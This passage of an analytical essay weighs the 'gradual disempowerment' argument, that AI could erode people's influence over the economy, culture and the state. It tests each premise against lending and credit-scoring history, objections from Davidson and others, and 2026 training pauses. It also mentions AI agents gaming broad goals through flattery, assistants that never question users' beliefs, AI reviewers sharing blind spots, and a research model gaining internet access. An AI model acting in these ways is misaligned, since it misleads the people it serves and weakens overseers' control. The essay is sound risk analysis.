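4. Losses of influence over the economy, culture and the state make one another worse.
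5. People cannot reverse the result.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of power and resources shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer get what they need. The figures below are invented.

| | Size of the economy | Amount people control | Share people control |
|---|---|---|---|
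| Today | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Relative disempowerment only | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Relative and absolute disempowerment | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% |

In the second row, people are more than five times as rich as today, but they have little say over what happens to the other 95 per cent of the economy. In the third row, they also have little say, and they are poorer than today.

The first kind of loss can lead to the second through prices. If a family's income rises fivefold while AI-run companies bid up the price of land and electricity twentyfold, the family can afford only a quarter as much of either. In the most extreme version of the argument, people die out because they cannot compete for the resources they need to survive.

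A purely relative loss is not obviously a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours accepts that a society controlled by benevolent AI could look like a utopia, and that humanity might one day willingly leave the future to AI successors. The worry is that people will give up control unintentionally, in a way few would endorse. Even a comfortable population would then depend on systems it could not replace to keep acting in its interests.

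### AI as the more competitive choice

To win a role, AI only has to outperform people on whatever measure decides who gets it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, considers teams of people and AI whose work reflects human values less faithfully than the work of people alone. If these teams are more efficient, they may still outcompete people working alone, and a growing share of important work would then serve human values less well.

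Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop investing in human skill before AI can replace it. Suppose a lender spends $40,000 to train an underwriter, who then earns it an extra $10,000 a year for ten years, a net gain of $60,000. If the lender's managers expect software to take over in three years, they count on only $30,000 and cancel the training. If the software actually needs ten years to become good enough, the lender is short of underwriters by the fourth year, and its managers may buy a poor system that they would otherwise have rejected.

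In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like this one overstate technology's role in deciding what happens. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Their decision depends on both how well AI works and how they interpret it. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail cause the failure by withdrawing their money.

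The objection adds uncertainty about the premise but doesn't clearly make it less likely. Managers who stop training underwriters because they expect automation are also acting on an interpretation, and they too help bring it about.

The algorithm in the car-loan experiment earned more than the underwriters did, yet Nissan's finance company still underwrote more than half its loans by hand years later. This supports Jedlička's point that adoption depends on people and can be slow.

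Credit is a poor guide to whether people will keep an advantage over general AI. Loan officers added most when they knew something the model didn't, such as whether a son would help with his father's payments. A general AI agent might be able to call the son and ask, which a credit-scoring model can't do. During the pandemic, car lenders that wanted more skilled underwriters struggled to find them. That shows how much a shortage matters, but nobody has shown that lenders had cut training because they expected software to take over.

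### Losing out by keeping people

This premise holds only if competition forces organisations across much of the economy, and in government, to drop even human review that is worth its cost.

Tom Davidson, who has studied how a small group could use AI to seize power, doubts that competition would be so hard to restrain. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he expects a few countries and companies to lead in AI, so perhaps only a few dozen people would have to agree to restrain it. Governments can regulate companies, and leaders with honest AI advisers would learn where their rivalry was leading. These leaders would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

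The two lenders that gave up worthwhile human review illustrate the last point. If they promise each other to keep it, one could gain $4,600 by breaking the promise. But if they compete in the same way every year and the other lender responds by dropping review too, the lender that broke the promise gains $4,600 once and then forgoes $7,400 every year. Even a fairly impatient lender should therefore keep its promise.

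This works only if the other lender notices the breach, which it may not if the lender that cheats keeps a clerk like Dan who approves everything. Both lenders must also expect to be competing again next year. An AI company that expected to pull permanently ahead of its rivals would have less reason to fear their response.

A co-author of the original paper raised further objections in the discussion under Kulveit's comment, *Also very rough response*. Leaders may fail to agree because there is no obviously fair way to divide the gains from cooperation. Some may knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then does as it pleases. Each leader who takes that bargain gains power in the short term, so more patient leaders have to compete harder to survive.

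Davidson himself suggests a technical obstacle. Two countries might want their AI systems to check each other before the countries sign an agreement. A thorough check would require each system to inspect the other's code and training data. Neither country would allow this, because the other's unverified system might send the secrets back to its own country.

Lending offers little direct support for the premise. Loan buyers did more than competitors to spread credit scores among mortgage lenders, and competition did not push car lenders towards a single method between 2018 and 2022. Newcomers made established subprime lenders less cautious, though not necessarily by causing them to remove people from lending decisions.

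### What AI developers did in 2026

According to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026), OpenAI announced a two-week pause in August 2026 in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

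A leading developer can therefore stop without waiting for its rivals, at least for a short time. An eleven-day halt is a weak test of the premise, because a company can stop for that long without losing its market, and this developer had its own strong interest in containing the model. The pauses also affected the development of new models rather than their use, so no bank or hospital had to return any decisions to people.

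Companies that agree to stop together may face a legal risk that they wouldn't face by stopping independently. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work need not wait for a waiver.

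The suit is only an allegation and does not show that a court would forbid a joint pause. But executives who fear years of litigation may avoid discussing one. Legal caution is justified because competitors who agree to hold back a product can harm their customers. Most of the antitrust experts who answered in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

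A government could avoid the problem by requiring every developer to stop, because the companies then would not need to agree among themselves. Mortgage lenders, for instance, did not need a pact to switch to a new credit score, because the FHFA could tell the two main mortgage buyers to accept it. This solution works only if the government still acts for people, and the argument's next premise is a reason to doubt that it will.

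### Institutions that need people

People influence institutions in two ways. The first is by voting, buying and complaining, which Kulveit and colleagues call explicit control. The second is through institutions' dependence on them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which gives even a selfish ruler a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," and argued that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them.

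Suppose a government raises 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. If half the workers strike, it loses 40 per cent of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. If AI-run companies instead paid 95 per cent of the revenue and taxes on wages supplied the other 5 per cent, the same strike would cost the government only 2.5 per cent. Citizens would still have the same right to vote, but much less power to make a government respect the result.

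One objection is that many institutions already do not serve people well. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* cites a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 American policy issues between 1981 and 2002, which found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, they generally lost. If that is right, being needed as workers did not give ordinary Americans much influence over policy, so no longer being needed might harm them less than Duvenaud fears. But it would also mean that they are closer to having no influence.

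Pensioners are a different sort of counterexample. Governments support them at great expense although most no longer work, which suggests that votes and moral obligations matter too. However, pensioners have always lived in countries that needed their children and grandchildren to work, so it is unclear how long those obligations would last in a country that needed almost no workers.

Credit scoring cannot test it either, because lenders replaced some of the people who made decisions but still needed borrowers who earned wages and repaid their loans. They did not need Ben in particular, so if a scorecard wrongly refuses him, his main protections are the law and the chance that another lender will accept him. Through the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, elected politicians imposed duties on lenders that scorecards also had to meet. This is a modest sign that explicit control can work, at least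 in a country that depends on its workers.

### Everyone or almost everyone

Davidson accepts that most people could lose power in this way, but he doubts that everyone would. If AI does all the work, the income should go to whoever owns the AI and other capital, and the owners are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could produce more of them until those wages fell to the cost of running them, and governments could tax what was left. On this view, a small group of people would probably hold nearly all the power. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power while AI does what people want is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals people did not intend).

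Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Another participant added that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. If everyone lived on investments or government payments, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

People may also keep formal power after losing real power. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the Crown in the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in his name, but he no longer decides how much they collect or where the money goes. Similarly, shareholders or presidents might remain nominally in charge of AI systems that really serve the company or the state.

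Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost their power through open conflict. Charles I lost a war and was executed, and his son James II was deposed. The example is good evidence that a title can outlast its power, but weak evidence that people can lose power gradually without a fight.

The two sides also mean different things by "aligned". Kulveit asks whom an aligned AI would obey. If government systems served the state as an institution, elected officials might do little more than sign what the systems produced. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. Davidson asks why the officials would not notice and change the systems' goals.

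A commenter on the original post, *Gradual disempowerment*, suggests one reason, in what they call a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". An AI that satisfies people's preferences will not necessarily make them wiser. Someone who prefers not to question a cherished belief may get an assistant that never questions it, even if the belief ruins them. Davidson found a similar idea more convincing than he had expected. Developers might be able to build a truthful AI but choose not to sell it, because customers prefer flattery and honest warnings make the company look bad. He still thought this pressure was unlikely to suppress every warning, since company employees would want truthful AI for their own use.

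Credit scoring fits Davidson's version better. Decisions that thousands of underwriters once made came to depend on a small number of managers at Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae and Fair Isaac. People still held the power, which matters for the argument because a few powerful people can change their minds, quarrel or lose an election.

### Losses that reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues expect economic power to shape culture and politics, and cultural change to alter economic and political behaviour. A company that earns its money from AI can pay for lobbying and for media that praise automation. Voters who come to admire automation may then elect politicians who remove the rules that slowed the company down.

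In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that critics answer concerns about one part of society by relying on another. When he warns about jobs, they answer that the state will redistribute income. When he warns about the state, they rely on culture and democratic institutions to restrain it, and when he warns about culture, they rely on the economy or the government. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all three systems may come to need people less at the same time.

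Whether such losses feed on themselves or die out depends on how much of each loss spreads. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy. This costs them 10r points of influence over politics, which costs them a further 10r² points over the economy, and so on. If r is below 1, the losses add up to

10 + 10r + 10r² + … = 10/(1 − r).

With r at 0.5, the total is 20 points. With r at 1.2, each loss is larger than the last, and the losses continue until people have no influence left. But if protests, elections and new laws halved each further loss, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6 and the total would be 25 points.

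Jedlička's main criticism is that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that they describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, although social conflict has often changed the course of history. He expects the prospect of very advanced AI to provoke such conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives. In the terms of the example, Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why r might be high but say too little about what would lower it.

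Two more pessimistic papers suggest why opposition might not come. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural disempowerment conceals itself, because culture shapes the preferences people use to judge whether they have lost anything. If AI gradually changed what people want, they might be content with the result. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, imagines elections continuing while representatives merely ratify what algorithms recommend. Both papers describe possibilities without measuring them. The first is also hard to test, because the public's contentment would not show whether it had lost its independence.

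Davidson expects people to keep control of culture as long as they have the money to choose what they read and watch. He argues that people harmed by AI content will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who do well. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what people choose to buy, so money protects them less than it seems to. He points to anonymous social media accounts whose owners have almost no money but, in his view, influence some very rich people.

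Another commenter compared this with the court of Louis XVI, whose members read Voltaire even though he mocked people like them, because few of their defenders were as witty. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. Even if supporters of human control paid for only 1 per cent of AI-written content, that content might be as entertaining as the rest, and people could choose it if they found it more appealing.

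The cases from credit and public services include feedback that reinforced a system and feedback that stopped one. Looser underwriting rules seem to have raised house prices in the 1990s, which made it harder for other lenders to stay strict. But protests ended England's grading model, and a court case ended Robodebt even though the Australian government was counting on the savings. These two cases support Jedlička's claim that people resist, but they do not show that resistance would work if AI also wrote the news, advised ministers and generated most tax revenue.

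### Losing the means to recover

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic means of getting it back. The paper describes a sequence in which people hand over important authority, their ability to direct events erodes, and the means of restoring it disappear. Each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone does not show permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to take decisions back, replace the system or reform the institution that uses it.

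Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, ask what people would have to lose. They define control as the ability to set goals that one can plausibly attain, and then to attain them reliably. This requires four things:

- the ability to set goals and revise them;
- a working loop of observing, deciding and acting;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
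- subordinate goals that fit the main ones.

They add that control is a matter of degree. A person or group can lose it at one level but keep it at another, and one group can lose it while another does not.

A lender that lets software decide every application has given up control of individual cases. It may still control its lending as a whole if its managers can see how many loans default, decide on a new cutoff and put it into effect. Ben has no such control because he cannot change the cutoff or make anyone read his file. If the software suddenly failed, a lender with one remaining underwriter would still have the right to decide cases by hand but would not have enough staff to do it.

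By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If payment software failed and shops could not sell food, customers would lose something they cared about even though no machine had taken charge. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far short of superintelligence can already cause some loss of control. That is a much weaker claim than permanent disempowerment, but it means the early steps toward disempowerment could happen with ordinary systems.

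*The many paths to permanent disempowerment* describes eight routes by which people could lose power permanently even if they had solved the problem of building AI that lets them shut it down. Some of these routes begin with the choices of the people the AI serves. Those people may never use a working off switch, either because they are content or because shutting down the system would also close the hospitals and power stations that depend on it.

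Davidson is more hopeful because the process is gradual. People would have years to watch the problem develop and would understand it far better than anyone does today. They could also put millions of very capable AIs to work on safety research, so slight misalignment might not persist. Kulveit answers that weaker AI would already have changed the institutions that build and direct those AIs. Even solving the technical problem would leave open whose interests the AI served.

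Humans could permanently lose part of their influence over the future without losing all of it. One commenter considered a world in which only 1 per cent of people take honest AI advice seriously. Those people might keep their share of influence while the rest lost theirs, which would cut human influence to a hundredth. The commenter described this as a one-time loss and hoped that those who listened could help the others.

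Lending history gives some support to the idea that waiting makes recovery harder, since lenders short of underwriters could not quickly train new ones. But none of the lending cases shows permanent lock-in. Even Classic FICO is due to be retired, and the Chinese small-business lender brought back loan officers by hiring people other companies had kept on.

### How far credit scoring resembles advanced AI

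A credit-scoring model makes one kind of prediction, and people do nearly everything else. They set the cutoff, examine the model, hear complaints, write the rules and decide when to change suppliers. General AI could also take over many of these tasks, which is the most important reason to worry more about it than about credit scoring. A bank might use one AI to approve loans and another to review the approvals, and its regulator might use a third to examine the bank. Staff who wanted to replace any of these systems might ask an AI to compare the alternatives.

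Having AI review AI can be safe. Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. The danger is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the system it reviews. Suppose an AI is wrong in 200 of 10,000 cases. An independent reviewer that catches 90 per cent of the errors leaves 20 uncorrected. A reviewer that shares the AI's blind spot for half of the errors, and catches 90 per cent of the rest, leaves 110. A bank that bought both systems from one developer might be unable to tell which kind of reviewer it had.

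People also define a score's purpose more tightly than an AI agent's. A lender can state what counts as a bad loan and see how often its borrowers default. A company might tell an agent to "improve customer relations" and leave it to decide what that means. The agent might raise satisfaction ratings by being agreeable to customers while leaving their problems unsolved. The broader the goal, the harder it is to tell whether the system has achieved it or only a poor substitute.

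General AI could also weaken some kinds of lock-in. AI agents could cheaply do much of the technical work of accepting a new credit score, and could make it easier to switch AI suppliers. They would do much less to help a company return to human decisions, since it would still have to find people with the right skills. Easy switching between suppliers could even hide the loss of those people, because the market would look competitive.

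AI might also help preserve human skill. It could explain its recommendations, point out the evidence against them, and give trainees thousands of realistic cases to practise on. Seeing an algorithm's reasons helped the loan reviewers Wang and colleagues studied. But employers may not pay for this training once they no longer expect to need the trainees.

The public regulator's role is harder to assess. In mortgage lending, two dominant buyers made it easier to impose a standard, and their regulator later made it possible to replace a standard. Most users of general AI have no such dominant buyer, so nobody can require them all to adopt it at once. But if they adopt it one by one and come to regret it, no single regulator may be able to help them all reverse the decision.

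People also have much more reason to resist losing control over their whole society than they had to defend human underwriting. Few voters cared whether a person or a scorecard approved their neighbour's mortgage, and many borrowers were glad of a faster answer. The lack of a campaign to save underwriters is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond if they expected to lose their livelihoods and their influence over government. It does suggest that they may not object to the early steps, when each new system is useful and replaces only a few people's judgement.
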